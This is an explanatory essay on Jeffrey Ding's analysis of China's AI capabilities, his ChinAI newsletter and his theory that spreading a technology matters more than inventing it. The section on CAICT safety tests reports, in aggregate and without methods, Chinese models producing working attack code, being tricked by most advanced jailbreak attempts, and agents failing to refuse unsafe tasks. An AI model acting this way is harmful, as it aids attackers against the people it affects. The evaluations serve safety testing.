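# Jeffrey Ding on China's AI capabilities and the spread of technology

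## Ding's career, the ChinAI newsletter and his assessments of China's AI

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies change the balance of power between states, particularly how artificial intelligence may change it between the United States and China. He earned his doctorate at the University of Oxford, where as a graduate student he was also China lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute. He held a postdoctoral fellowship at Stanford before joining George Washington. In 2018 he started ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese writing on AI, and published a widely read report on China's AI strategy. His book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), argues that countries gain more from spreading a new technology through their economies than from inventing it first.

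Ding's work repeatedly uses the terms general-purpose technology, innovation capacity and diffusion capacity. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, finds uses across most of the economy and depends on further inventions in the industries that adopt it. On *Research*, the publications page of his website, Ding calls electricity the prototype. Generators and motors improved for decades, and electric power spread to lighting, transport, factories and homes, but factory owners gained little until engineers had redesigned machines and floor plans around small motors. Innovation capacity is a country's ability to produce advances that are new to the world. Diffusion capacity is its ability to spread and adopt advances across its economy, wherever they came from. Building the first good generator takes innovation capacity, but a country with diffusion capacity can bring electricity to every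 workshop using foreign generators.

Ding's early assessments of China dealt almost entirely with innovation capacity and the inputs to it. They grew out of the translations.

### How ChinAI works

In *ChinAI Newsletter*, a feed of audio versions, Ding describes the project as a bet that Chinese people writing in Chinese are the best informed on many questions about Chinese AI. In ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)* (2025), he says that anyone who wants to learn about China should "read the stuff that smart Chinese people are reading and writing."

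Ding thinks English-language readers miss this material because translation runs mostly one way. In an essay that TechNode, a site covering Chinese technology, republished in April 2019, he observed that Chinese outlets translate and analyse a breakthrough from DeepMind or OpenAI, or a Western policy report, within a day or two. China's science and technology press is large and competitive enough to support that work. English-language coverage of Chinese writing is much slower.

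His sources range widely. For ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from the summer of 2026, he drew on Leiphone, a technology news portal; Huxiu, which publishes users' essays and its own reporting; the *Beijing Cultural Review*, a journal of political thought; China's largest community site for software developers; and a government research institute, among others. In each of these roundups, he previews ten recent articles, and readers vote on which one he will translate the following week. Paying subscribers' votes count for more, but everyone receives the same newsletter.

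A typical issue of ChinAI opens with a joke and moves to a "feature translation". Ding explains where the piece comes from, describes what he learned from it, gives the original Chinese where the wording matters, and links to a translation of the text. The issue ends with four recommended readings. The selection reflects Ding's browsing and his subscribers' tastes, so it is not a survey of Chinese opinion. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, for example, he admitted that he had hoped for an article about people who resist AI, but his readers voted overwhelmingly for the white paper.

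### One issue in detail: the CAICT safety tests

The white paper came from CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT helps set technical standards and has run safety tests on AI models since April 2024. Ding returned to CAICT in ChinAI issue 351, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, on March 16, 2026. His readers had picked CAICT's announcement of a new round of tests. Companies could register their models, testing would run through June and July, and CAICT would then issue certificates and publicise the results. The announcement gave few details, so Ding translated a November 2025 CAICT report that recapped earlier tests.

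Its main results cover 15 models that write computer code. Nine are from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated the risk "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, has the better English account of how the testers arrived at those ratings. The testers had the models turn written requests into code, rewrite existing code, and explain code in words. They checked for faulty output and for whether the models would help an attacker. People without expertise who asked for code in plain language obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to trick them. They resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious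 ends 53.7% of the time.

Ding also picked out several findings about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, which checking only the final answers could miss. Researchers at Peking University found that an innocent prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree, or random garbled characters, could make R1 reason endlessly. CAICT also reported that harmful output from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attacks designed to elicit such output.

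Concordia AI had summarised the same report in English some months before. Ding added the text itself, the breakdown by company, the material on R1, and a correction of his own earlier work. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025), he had gone back to three Chinese safety benchmarks to see whether anyone was maintaining them. One had not been used to test new models since January 2024, and another had not been updated since December 2023. CAICT was publishing results every quarter, but Ding thought their scope was shrinking. The 2024 tests had covered topics such as a model's "appeal for power", while the first results of 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact. In issue 351 he wrote that he had been wrong, because he had missed the coding tests.

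He may have conceded slightly too much. A later issue of AI Safety in China still described CAICT's published results for 2025 as narrower than its 2024 framework, covering only hallucination and coding security. CAICT widened the framework considerably in February 2026, adding deception, loss of control and the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), but the test categories it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that list. In its first 2026 results, agents running on users' devices seldom produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe tasks. The next round, which Ding previewed that summer, suggested the same pattern. Because CAICT anonymises most of its results, readers can learn a fair amount about Chinese models in general but little about any one developer.

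### "Deciphering China's AI Dream" and the AI Potential Index

Ding's best-known early work, *Deciphering China’s AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), used the same kind of source. It challenged four beliefs about a July 2017 plan by the State Council, China's cabinet, to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Ding argued that Chinese AI planning began before the State Council's plan. He pointed to a 2016 industrial plan that ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks, and to a $5 billion AI fund that the city of Tianjin had announced a month before the State Council acted. He also disputed the idea that Beijing directs everything from the top. Fifteen government offices shared the job of carrying out the plan, ministries were already competing for control of AI policy, and local governments, laboratories and private companies were pursuing their own interests.

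He also disputed the belief that nobody in China discussed AI ethics or safety. Researchers at the technology company Tencent and at CAICT had just published a book that called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. A few months later, Ding devoted a whole issue of ChinAI, *The Bostrom of China?* (2018), to a long essay on superintelligence by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang. His evidence on this point was thinner, and he reported a fact that counted against him, that only three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons worked at Chinese institutions.

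The remaining belief was that China was winning an AI arms race. To test it, Ding divided AI development into four drivers:

- hardware, meaning the chips that train and run AI systems
- data
- research and the development of algorithms
- the commercial ecosystem of AI companies and their investors

He then built the AI Potential Index. For each driver, he looked for measurable proxies and expressed each as a country's share of the world total. He averaged the proxies within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight. A score of 100 would mean that one country controlled all of the world's AI.

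| Driver | Proxy | China's share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| Hardware | Financing of makers of FPGAs (reprogrammable chips), 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| Research | Presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| Commercial ecosystem | Number of AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
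| Commercial ecosystem | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| Commercial ecosystem | Equity funding of AI start-ups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |

The driver averages for China and the United States, respectively, are 5.8 and 46.2 for hardware, 20 and 5.5 for data, 16.8 and 37.3 for research, and 25.9 and 41.1 for the commercial ecosystem. These give China an index score of 17 and the United States a score of 33. By this measure, China had about half of America's AI capability and led only in data.

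Some people thought data was the driver that mattered. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, called it the "primary means of production" and expected it to carry China past its weaknesses elsewhere. The index allows a check on how much more data would have to matter. If *w* is the weight of data relative to each of the other drivers, the two countries draw level when

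20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6

so *w* comes to about 5.2. Ding's own statement, that data would need "over four times" the weight of each other driver, is a loose rounding of the same calculation. He multiplied the data score by 2.29 and divided the others by 2.29, and 2.29 squared is about 5.2.

Ding called the index a first cut and told readers to focus on relative sizes more than exact numbers. He could use only proxies with reliable data for both countries. He had no figure for the American share of the world's data, so he used the number of phone users as a proxy. He could not quantify data quality or the presence of exceptional researchers. He left out supercomputers, where China had nearly caught up with the United States, because their link to AI was speculative.

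Estimates of investment also differed widely. The figure he used gives China 6.6% of world funding, while another report gave China 33.2% and the United States 51.1%. Putting the second pair of numbers into the formula raises China's score to about 19 and leaves America's at 33, so the United States still ranks ahead. The single proxy for data looks much weaker, since a count of phone users reveals little about what companies can do with the information they hold. No row in the table measures how many ordinary businesses use AI.

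### From Tencent's "pitifully few" engineers to Kimi K3

A year later Ding made the sceptical case more sharply, writing in the TechNode essay that Western observers "consistently overinflate" China's AI capabilities. He blamed sensational reporting, interest groups and ignorance of what Chinese companies were doing at the technical level. His main evidence was a Chinese essay by the investment writer Li Guofei, who had interviewed Tencent insiders. Li reported that Tencent's departments guarded their customer data as private property, so the company's algorithms had an imprecise picture of its users, and that the engineers working solely on better algorithms were "pitifully few". Another translated article argued that among China's technology giants only Baidu and Huawei were really doing AI. That June Ding testified at a hearing on China's technology held by the US-China Economic and Security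 Review Commission, which advises Congress. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, was also listed as a witness (USCC 2019).

Toner, Jenny Xiao and Ding wrote "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" for *Foreign Affairs* in 2023, after ChatGPT renewed alarm about China. They argued that Chinese developers of large language models trailed American ones, and that regulating AI in the United States would not give China the lead.

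Since then Ding's newsletter has followed chips and computing power closely. In ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* (2026), he translated a Leiphone retrospective on "all-in-one machines", servers sold with DeepSeek's models already installed. These spread through hospitals and local governments in early 2025, but the boom lasted only about four months. Some of the machines ran only cut-down versions of the models, and many buyers had mainly wanted the publicity. The same article described Chinese chip start-ups that were targeting an Nvidia product for running finished models rather than trying to match the chips that train the most advanced ones.

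The spring 2026 issues of Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* include two on DeepSeek and one on CANN, Huawei's software for programming its AI chips. Ding called DeepSeek a "road builder" and credited it with a "Huawei-like" mission. For the first DeepSeek issue, he translated an article titled "Don't Overestimate Nvidia; Don't Underestimate DeepSeek". He was still correcting inflated claims that summer, but narrower ones. News outlets had reported that the latest models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were trained entirely on Chinese chips, and Ding wrote that this was "just not true". He then credited the food-delivery company Meituan with the first trillion-parameter model trained entirely on Chinese chips, using 50,000 of them. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

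In July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) put its size at 2.8 trillion parameters and described alarm in Washington that China was rapidly erasing America's lead. K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, a composite of capability tests from the firm Artificial Analysis, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026). It ranked first among open models, whose parameters anyone may download. A month later, the subtitle of Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) presented Chinese models' catching up as fact.

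The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed, and complained in *On Kimi K3* (2026) that many people badly want to tell the story of Chinese open models catching up, often because they oppose AI regulation. His warning about motives is fair, but it doesn't change the test scores. As of December 2026 the best open models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months.

Ding's judgement of Chinese hardware has held up best. In 2018 he wrote that catching up in AI chips might take a long time, if it happened at all, and computing power is still the bottleneck. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese developers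 were working around the shortage, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributed their pursuit of other kinds of progress partly to such constraints.

His view of Chinese research has held up less well. In his 2018 report, he rated it as high in quality but lacking in fundamental innovation, with most researchers applying existing technology. K3 uses architectural changes that Moonshot devised and published itself. These arguably refine a design invented in America, but his description no longer fits the leading Chinese laboratories.

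The 2023 claim that Chinese language models were behind remains true, but the gap is now small enough that it is much less reassuring for American policymakers. A country with half of America's index score can also produce one of the top three models. The index averaged national shares of chips, people and money, whereas a frontier model needs enough of each inside one company.

The gap may soon be harder to judge. In *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable, which would take away outsiders' easiest way to examine them.

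## Why Ding thinks spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

Ding's 2018 index counted chips, researchers and start-ups, but not the ordinary businesses that might use AI, which are central to his later theory. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which won the 2025 Lepgold Book Prize for the best book in international relations, is about how technological revolutions allow one country to overtake another. In it, Ding argues against leading-sector theory, the idea that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of that theory, that great powers have reached the top through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

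### The case for dominating a new industry

Leading-sector theory makes economic sense. A new industry grows much faster than old ones, and at first only a few firms know how to make its products. The country that hosts those firms can charge the rest of the world high prices. Export earnings pay for larger factories and more research, and practice lowers costs, so latecomers face a competitor that is cheaper and more advanced. The industry also buys from suppliers and trains workers who later move elsewhere, which spreads some of the growth to the wider economy. Foreigners will eventually copy the product, but by then the leader may have moved on to the next one.

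For example, Britain dominated cotton textiles while it industrialised, and Germany dominated chemicals in the late nineteenth century. In a review of the book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Wellisz (2024) recalls the fear in the 1980s that Japan would overtake the United States through consumer electronics and semiconductors. Wellisz credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularising the theory.

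### From invention to economic leadership

Ding calls his alternative GPT diffusion theory, where "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology. The process it describes starts with an invention, which may happen anywhere. Early versions work badly and cost a lot, and few industries can use them.

Engineers in each industry then have to develop complementary inventions. Ding told The Wire China that the technology cannot have its full effect without them. A supermarket, for example, gained little from owning a computer until it also had barcodes, scanners and a stock database.

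Adoption spreads as more industries go through this process. In a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding said that the potential users of a general-purpose technology are "essentially all the sectors of the economy". This is why he distinguishes AI from electric vehicles and quantum technology. Productivity, the output an economy gets from its labour and capital, rises noticeably only after much of the economy has adapted. A country that adapts sooner and more thoroughly than its rivals has faster productivity growth for decades, and eventually leads.

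An example with invented numbers shows how breadth can matter more than speed. Suppose a new industry makes up 5% of a country's output and its productivity grows by 8% a year. It adds 0.05 × 8, or 0.4 percentage points, to national productivity growth. A general-purpose technology that raises productivity growth by one percentage point across industries making up 80% of output contributes 0.8 points. After 40 years, a country with the general-purpose technology would be about 17% more productive than an otherwise identical country with the new industry. A defender of leading-sector theory could answer that a successful new industry will not stay at 5% of output, and at 10% the two contributions are equal. The dispute therefore depends on how large leading industries became and how long their advantage lasted, so Ding turned to the historical record.

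The two theories also disagree about timing and about what governments should build.

| | Leading-sector theory | GPT diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Soon after the breakthrough, before rivals can compete | Often decades later, once many industries have adapted |
| The decisive stage | Innovation, and the monopoly profits it brings | Adoption at home, wherever the invention came from |
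| Where growth appears | In the new industry and its close partners | Across most of the economy |
| Institutions a country needs | Elite researchers, heavy research spending, close ties with key firms, protection of secrets | Education systems and technical associations that train many engineers |

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*, contains four reviews of Ding's book and his reply. In the reply, Ding gives "pride of place" to skill infrastructure, the education systems and technical associations that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a general-purpose technology. This emphasis follows from the rest of his theory. Inventions cross borders fairly easily, since a firm can buy a foreign machine, study its patent or hire its designer. But reworking thousands of ordinary factories around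 the machine takes many people who understand both the machine and the local trade, and no country can import them all. If two countries have access to the same invention, the supply of competent, unexceptional engineers determines which one benefits more from it.

These institutions changed form as the technology changed. In the First Industrial Revolution, mechanics' institutes held night lectures for working men, while in the Third, universities created computer science degrees. Ding says both served to broaden engineering knowledge and make it systematic, so that engineers could carry a method from one workplace to another.

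Parts of the argument are older than the book. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out in their review that the economist Albert Hirschman recommended investment in industries with strong links to the rest of the economy. Ding says he was inspired by the historian David Edgerton, who urged colleagues to study technology in use. Ding's contribution was to turn these ideas into an explanation of power transitions and to test it against the leading-sector account.

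### Three industrial revolutions

Ding first ran the tests in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), and published a shorter version in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024 as "The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership". For each revolution, he asked how soon the gains arrived, whether they came from inventing technologies or adopting them, how widely they spread, and which country had the engineers to spread them.

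Cotton was the great growth industry of the age, so Britain's rise to preeminence by the early nineteenth century seems to fit leading-sector theory. If cotton explains the rise, British growth should have jumped soon after the new spinning machines appeared, driven by profits from cotton exports, and other industries should have gained mainly through their dealings with the mills. GPT diffusion theory instead predicts a later surge across many industries.

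Ding found that the surge came later. He told ChinaTalk in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that the real driver was the "gradual, protracted diffusion of iron machine-making and mechanization" through the whole economy, which Britain managed better than France or the Netherlands. Britain's advantage in skills was its many capable mechanics. According to Drezner's summary of the book, trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs.

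The United States overtook Britain before the First World War. Leading-sector theory emphasizes the new chemical and electrical industries, which suggests that Germany should have led, since it had the most celebrated chemists and a strong system of scientific education. The theory also implies that the breakthroughs paid off fairly quickly. GPT diffusion theory emphasizes interchangeable parts and machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal. Earlier gunsmiths had filed each component to fit one gun, but precise machine tools let manufacturers make components that fitted any gun of the same model. The method then spread to sewing machines, bicycles and cars.

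Ding found that this slow spread of interchangeable manufacture explains America's rise better than the chemical breakthroughs. Germany's chemists did not make it the overall leader in productivity. Even in chemicals, as Wei and Solingen recount, the United States gained by applying basic processes at scale across many industries. America's advantage in skills was again in its average engineers, this time mechanical ones. Electricity, Ding's standard example, came too late to explain why America pulled ahead, since American factories made their largest gains from electric motors in the 1920s.

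Japan provides the most informative test because the two theories predict different outcomes. Leading-sector theory predicts that Japan would have overtaken the United States, since its leading industries grew faster than America's between 1960 and 1990 and its firms dominated the production of important electronic goods. In GPT diffusion theory, how widely computers spread matters more, and Ding found that the United States was ahead on this measure and that the gap widened in the 1990s. Japan's catch-up in income per head and productivity stalled in the same decade. According to a review by the historian Victor Seow, services were a particular weakness because computers did not change them deeply enough to raise productivity at scale. American universities had also trained more computer scientists.

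In his thesis, Ding addresses an objection under the name "Wintelism", after Windows and Intel. By the 1990s American companies controlled the most profitable parts of the personal computer, so leading-sector theory can partly explain America's recovery. But that still leaves open why Japan's earlier dominance was not enough.

The productivity gains from computers also arrived late, which fits Ding's theory. Drezner quotes the economist Robert Solow, who remarked in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The productivity boom came in the following decade.

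### The statistical test

Three revolutions are a small sample, and every country in it was a great power. Ding's thesis relied on these historical cases, and for the book he added a statistical chapter covering more countries. The chapter tests whether skill infrastructure in software engineering explains computerisation, the extent to which computers have spread. If Ding is right, countries that train software engineers broadly should computerise further. Drezner agrees that the quantitative evidence supports the book's argument, and Wei and Solingen treat the chapter as a check on whether the historical findings generalise.

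The test covers only the theory's link from skills to adoption. It cannot show that wide adoption makes a country an economic leader, because very few countries have been leaders. The causation could also run the other way, since more students will want computer science degrees where many businesses use computers. Rich countries can also more easily afford both the computers and the degrees.

The spread of a technology is also hard to measure. Seow asks what counts as successful uptake and who decides, since technical systems that look coherent from a distance are often uneven in practice. A count of computers would not distinguish a machine that transformed a business from one that went unused. Measuring the spread of AI presents the same problem, because some Chinese hospitals and local governments bought DeepSeek servers for publicity in 2025.

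### Which technologies count

Drezner accepts that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors. He mainly objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight. He argues that unless analysts can recognise a general-purpose technology in advance, they can learn little from the theory about the present, and that green technology might yet prove more widespread than AI.

Ding replies that forecasting is imperfect but possible. He cites the economist Sergio Petralia, who collects the patents that use vocabulary related to a technology and counts how many technical classes they fall into. A technology that appears in patents for farming, medicine and metalworking is a better candidate to spread widely than one confined to a single field. This is a reasonable way to choose among technologies today, but it helps less with the historical cases, where Ding already knew which technologies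 had spread.

Ding's thesis lists iron and steam power as candidates for Britain's leading sectors, and iron and the steam engine as candidates for its general-purpose technologies. Much therefore depends on classification, and a critic who counted iron as a leading sector could claim much of the British evidence for the older theory. Ding's best defense is that he also tested when and where the gains came. A late and broad surge is hard to reconcile with early monopoly profits, however the technologies are classified.

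The same worry applies to skill infrastructure. Wei and Solingen want Ding to say beforehand which arrangements work, instead of inferring it from countries that succeeded. Ding concedes that he does not do this. He suggests that decentralised education and research systems may adapt better when demand for skills shifts, and leaves the question to later work.

Ding responds in a similar way to Drezner's criticism that the book leaves out politics altogether. Policies that favour one industry benefit a small group that will lobby for them, whereas the benefits of diffusion are spread thinly over many people. That may explain why governments neglect diffusion, but it also makes Ding's advice harder to follow. Drezner adds that few politicians plan for gains that are decades away. Ding offers the workforce programmes in America's CHIPS and Science Act as a counterexample, if the government carries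 them out in full. Beyond that, he says that his job was to find the answer and that using it is up to politicians.

### Other reasons countries grow

Economies grow for many reasons, and a historical case can rarely isolate one. Besides leading-sector theory, Ding tested two other explanations against his own, and he judged his own stronger. The first of the two is that foreign threats push countries to innovate. The second, known as varieties of capitalism, is that a country's strengths in innovation depend on how it organises its markets, firms and labour.

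In his review, the political scientist David Kang proposes simpler explanations for why Japan did not match the American economy, including that it had too few people, about a third of the US population. Ding answers that the share was about half and that Japan's economic challenge to the United States was real, because in the early 1990s its income per head peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total GDP reached 71%.

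The 85% and 71% figures cannot be based on the same prices. Half as many people earning 85% as much would produce about 42% of American GDP, so the 71% presumably reflects market exchange rates when the yen was very strong. Kang is therefore probably right that Japan was never going to have the larger economy. But Ding set out to explain productivity, and population does not explain why Japan's productivity stopped catching up.

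Ding's reply deals with population but not with Kang's other explanation, culture, which is harder to dismiss. Kang describes a complacent country that avoided economic reform and grew by only 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019. Japan's property and stock market bubbles also burst at the start of that period. Firms that are short of money and reluctant to change will buy fewer computers, so slow computerisation may have been partly a result of Japan's stagnation.

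Kang thinks China has better prospects. With four times America's population, it needs only a quarter of American income per head to match America's total output. He also cites a figure from Ding's own book, in which productivity gains accounted for 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007. Ding rejects the emphasis on population because a large population also absorbs resources for welfare and domestic security. He prefers a measure that combines GDP with GDP per head, and he notes that China, with about 65% of American GDP, is further from catching up with America than Japan was at its peak.

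### Whether innovation and diffusion can be separated

Countries that invent a technology often adopt it early too, because they have the suppliers, the first customers and the people who understand it best. Wei and Solingen suggest that an early monopoly may make wide diffusion more likely, in which case the two theories describe successive stages of one process. They consider Japan the crucial exception, since it led in key industries without spreading computers widely.

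The effects of invention and diffusion are harder to separate in Britain's case. The economics paper *Why Britain?* examines how much of Britain's growth came from which fields its inventors worked in, because inventions in some fields help many other fields while inventions elsewhere help few. It reports that Britain led France in inventing steam engines and textile technologies, while France led in papermaking and shoemaking. On this account, innovation mattered a great deal if it happened in fields that helped many others. This is consistent with Ding's view that broad connections between industries drive growth, but it gives inventors much more of the credit.

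Ding concedes that a country's capacity to innovate and its capacity to spread technology are often highly correlated. His theory therefore leads to a different assessment than one based on innovation alone only where the two diverge. He argues that they diverged in the Soviet Union after the Second World War and diverge in China now.

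## Whether China lags in spreading AI through its economy

Ding says China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is strong at innovation but weak at spreading new technology through its economy. The term compares a country's ability to invent with its own ability to adopt, so China could adopt AI as quickly as the United States and still have a deficit if it were even better at inventing. Ding thinks that China has a deficit and also trails the United States in using AI.

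Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, first published in 2023, drew the idea from two earlier rising powers. The United States before the First World War was better at adopting technology than at inventing it, while the Soviet Union after the Second World War was the reverse. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, and foreign observers who judged it by its inventions overestimated it, because its ordinary factories were much less impressive. In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), a summary for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Ding cites a 1969 CIA assessment that the "average level of Soviet technology in use" trailed that of America and Western Europe in every major branch of industry. Soviet managers had little reason to modernise, because stopping a production line to install new machines could make them miss their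 output quotas.

The Soviet case shows that a country can be good at inventing technology and still be slow to adopt it, but the causes do not easily apply to China. Ding lists openness to trade among the conditions that help a country adopt technology, and China is far more open than the Soviet Union was. Chinese companies also compete fiercely with one another. The argument that China lags therefore depends on measurements of China itself.

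### Sorting the Global Innovation Index

Ding presented his main measurement to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in February 2023, in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*. He used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization ranks countries on many indicators. He sorted indicators into two groups. The innovation group includes the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. The diffusion group includes the strength of links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rankings within each group, so a lower average is better.

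| | Innovation capacity | Diffusion capacity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |
| China's distance behind | 1.9 | 20.3 | |

China ranks almost level with the United States on innovation but about 20 places behind on diffusion. If the diffusion ranking measures what Ding thinks it does, anyone who looked only at innovation would badly misjudge the competition.

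Averaging rankings is a crude method. A country that comes 10th on four indicators and 110th on a fifth averages 30th, though it ranks nowhere near 30th on any of them. Rankings also don't show how far apart countries are, since countries ten places apart may be nearly identical or very different. Weighting the indicators equally assumes that each matters equally to the spread of technology, and Ding gives no evidence that it does.

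The sorting is also open to dispute. Links between universities and businesses help firms adopt new methods, but they also produce inventions. Corporate research counts as innovation, yet firms that do research are usually better at using other people's discoveries.

A larger problem is that the groups may partly measure a country's size and wealth. A country with 1.4 billion people will probably have three excellent universities and three companies with huge research budgets, even if its typical firm is backward. Size gives no such advantage on indicators of typical conditions. By the same method, the United States has a gap of 15 places between innovation and diffusion, which suggests that this advantage matters. China's gap is more than twice as large, but China is also much poorer, and poorer countries tend to use less advanced technology. Ding could fairly answer that using less advanced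 technology is a large part of why a country is poor. But then the index may show only that China is a large middle-income country, and India or Brazil might show a similar pattern.

The rankings also measure how far technology had spread by about 2020, not how fast it was spreading. Ding himself mentions the "advantages of backwardness", the idea that latecomers sometimes adopt technology faster than the pioneers did. China could have ranked low in 2020 and improved rapidly since.

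He makes a stronger case for preferring adoption measures in general. In the same testimony he cites the economist Jakob Madsen's estimate that 93% of productivity gains in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. He also cites Michelle Alexopoulos's finding that research spending and patents tracked later productivity less closely than measures of how widely people shared information about new products and processes. Both findings support measuring diffusion, though neither concerns China's record.

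### Cloud computing, skills and censorship

Most of Ding's other evidence comes from older digital technologies. He reasons that a country that was slow to adopt computers and software will probably be slow to adopt AI. The International Telecommunication Union's ICT Development Index combines measures of access to and use of information technology. Citing the union's 2017 report, Ding put China 83rd in the world on the index, 67 places behind the United States.

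Ding's 2023 testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, added figures on cloud computing, which lets firms rent computing power and software over the internet. In 2018 more than 85% of American firms used the cloud, over twice the Chinese rate. A later essay, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, reports that only 5% of small and medium-sized Chinese firms used cloud hosting in 2013. According to a Chinese industry report from 2020, fewer than a tenth of these firms had begun projects that used data and predictions to improve their operations.

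The cloud lets a small firm rent an AI model without buying servers or hiring people to run them. Ding blames government policy for part of the delay. Censorship and rules on where data must be stored made it hard for small firms to use foreign services, and large state-owned companies were reluctant to let outsiders hold their data. That reluctance may also help explain why hospitals and local governments bought servers with DeepSeek's models already installed in 2025, when renting would have been simpler.

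Language models gave the censors a new problem because users can ask about anything. Draft rules from April 2023 required developers to verify the truth of their training data, which is close to impossible for text collected from across the internet. The government later relaxed some of the provisions. Ding still expects censorship to slow adoption, but it did not keep models off the market: the same essay reports that Chinese laboratories released more than 100 large language models in the first half of 2023. Censorship may still limit what businesses do with them, though probably not for uses such as scheduling factory maintenance, which have little to do with politics.

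His figures on skills are the most relevant to his theory. His minimum standard for AI education is that a university employs at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference. In 2020–21, 29 Chinese universities met this standard, compared with 159 American ones. Between 2015 and 2019, American researchers also produced more than twice as many AI papers with authors from both universities and companies. In 2019, Xinhua, China's state news agency, listed weak exchange between universities and industry among five main shortcomings in the country's AI workforce.

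The university count is an odd test of Ding's theory because it measures research, while Ding emphasises competent, unexceptional engineers. It would exclude a technical college that trained thousands of people to install AI systems in factories if none of the college's staff published at a top conference. It also ignores how many students each university teaches.

Since then, universities across China have also adopted an undergraduate major in AI, which the Ministry of Education approved in 2018. Ding reports that 7% of respondents to a February 2021 survey of people working on or studying computer vision had taken the major. A student who began a four-year degree in 2019 graduated in 2023, the year of both testimonies, so his figures from 2020–21 could not show the major's effect on the workforce. Graduates may still be poorly prepared, because many Chinese universities lack the computing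 power and data for practical work, according to a white paper by Baidu and Zhejiang University that Ding cites.

Low cloud adoption is the part of this evidence with the best recent support. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, still describes Chinese cloud adoption as relatively low and says this makes it harder to roll out upgrades widely. The ICT ranking is outdated. Ding's essay, written after April 2024, says China "ranks 83rd", based on a report that was then about seven years old.

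### Sharing between civilian and military industry

Ding finds a similar weakness in how technology moves between China's civilian and military industries. Many American policymakers believe that China has a decisive advantage here, because the state can order companies to share. Chinese assessments describe a large gap in America's favour. In a working paper, *The Best of Both Worlds?*, Ding tries to settle the matter by measuring how far the two sectors share assets through four channels:

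- research and development
- technology and technical know-how
- infrastructure
- financial investment

Ding checked the measure against assessments of the Soviet Union and then applied it to China's policy of "military-civil fusion". He found that China lags well behind the United States in efficiently using the same technologies, facilities and personnel for military and civilian purposes.

This is useful evidence against the assumption that a powerful state can spread technology by command. But it concerns technology shared between arms makers and civilian firms, and most of that technology is not AI. A country could be bad at this sharing and still get AI into shops, banks and hospitals.

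### The case that China spreads AI well

Several prominent Americans now accept that diffusion matters and think China is better at it. CSIS cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu, who argue that artificial general intelligence is distracting American companies while China concentrates on practical uses. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, also asks whether the United States is pursuing the wrong goal.

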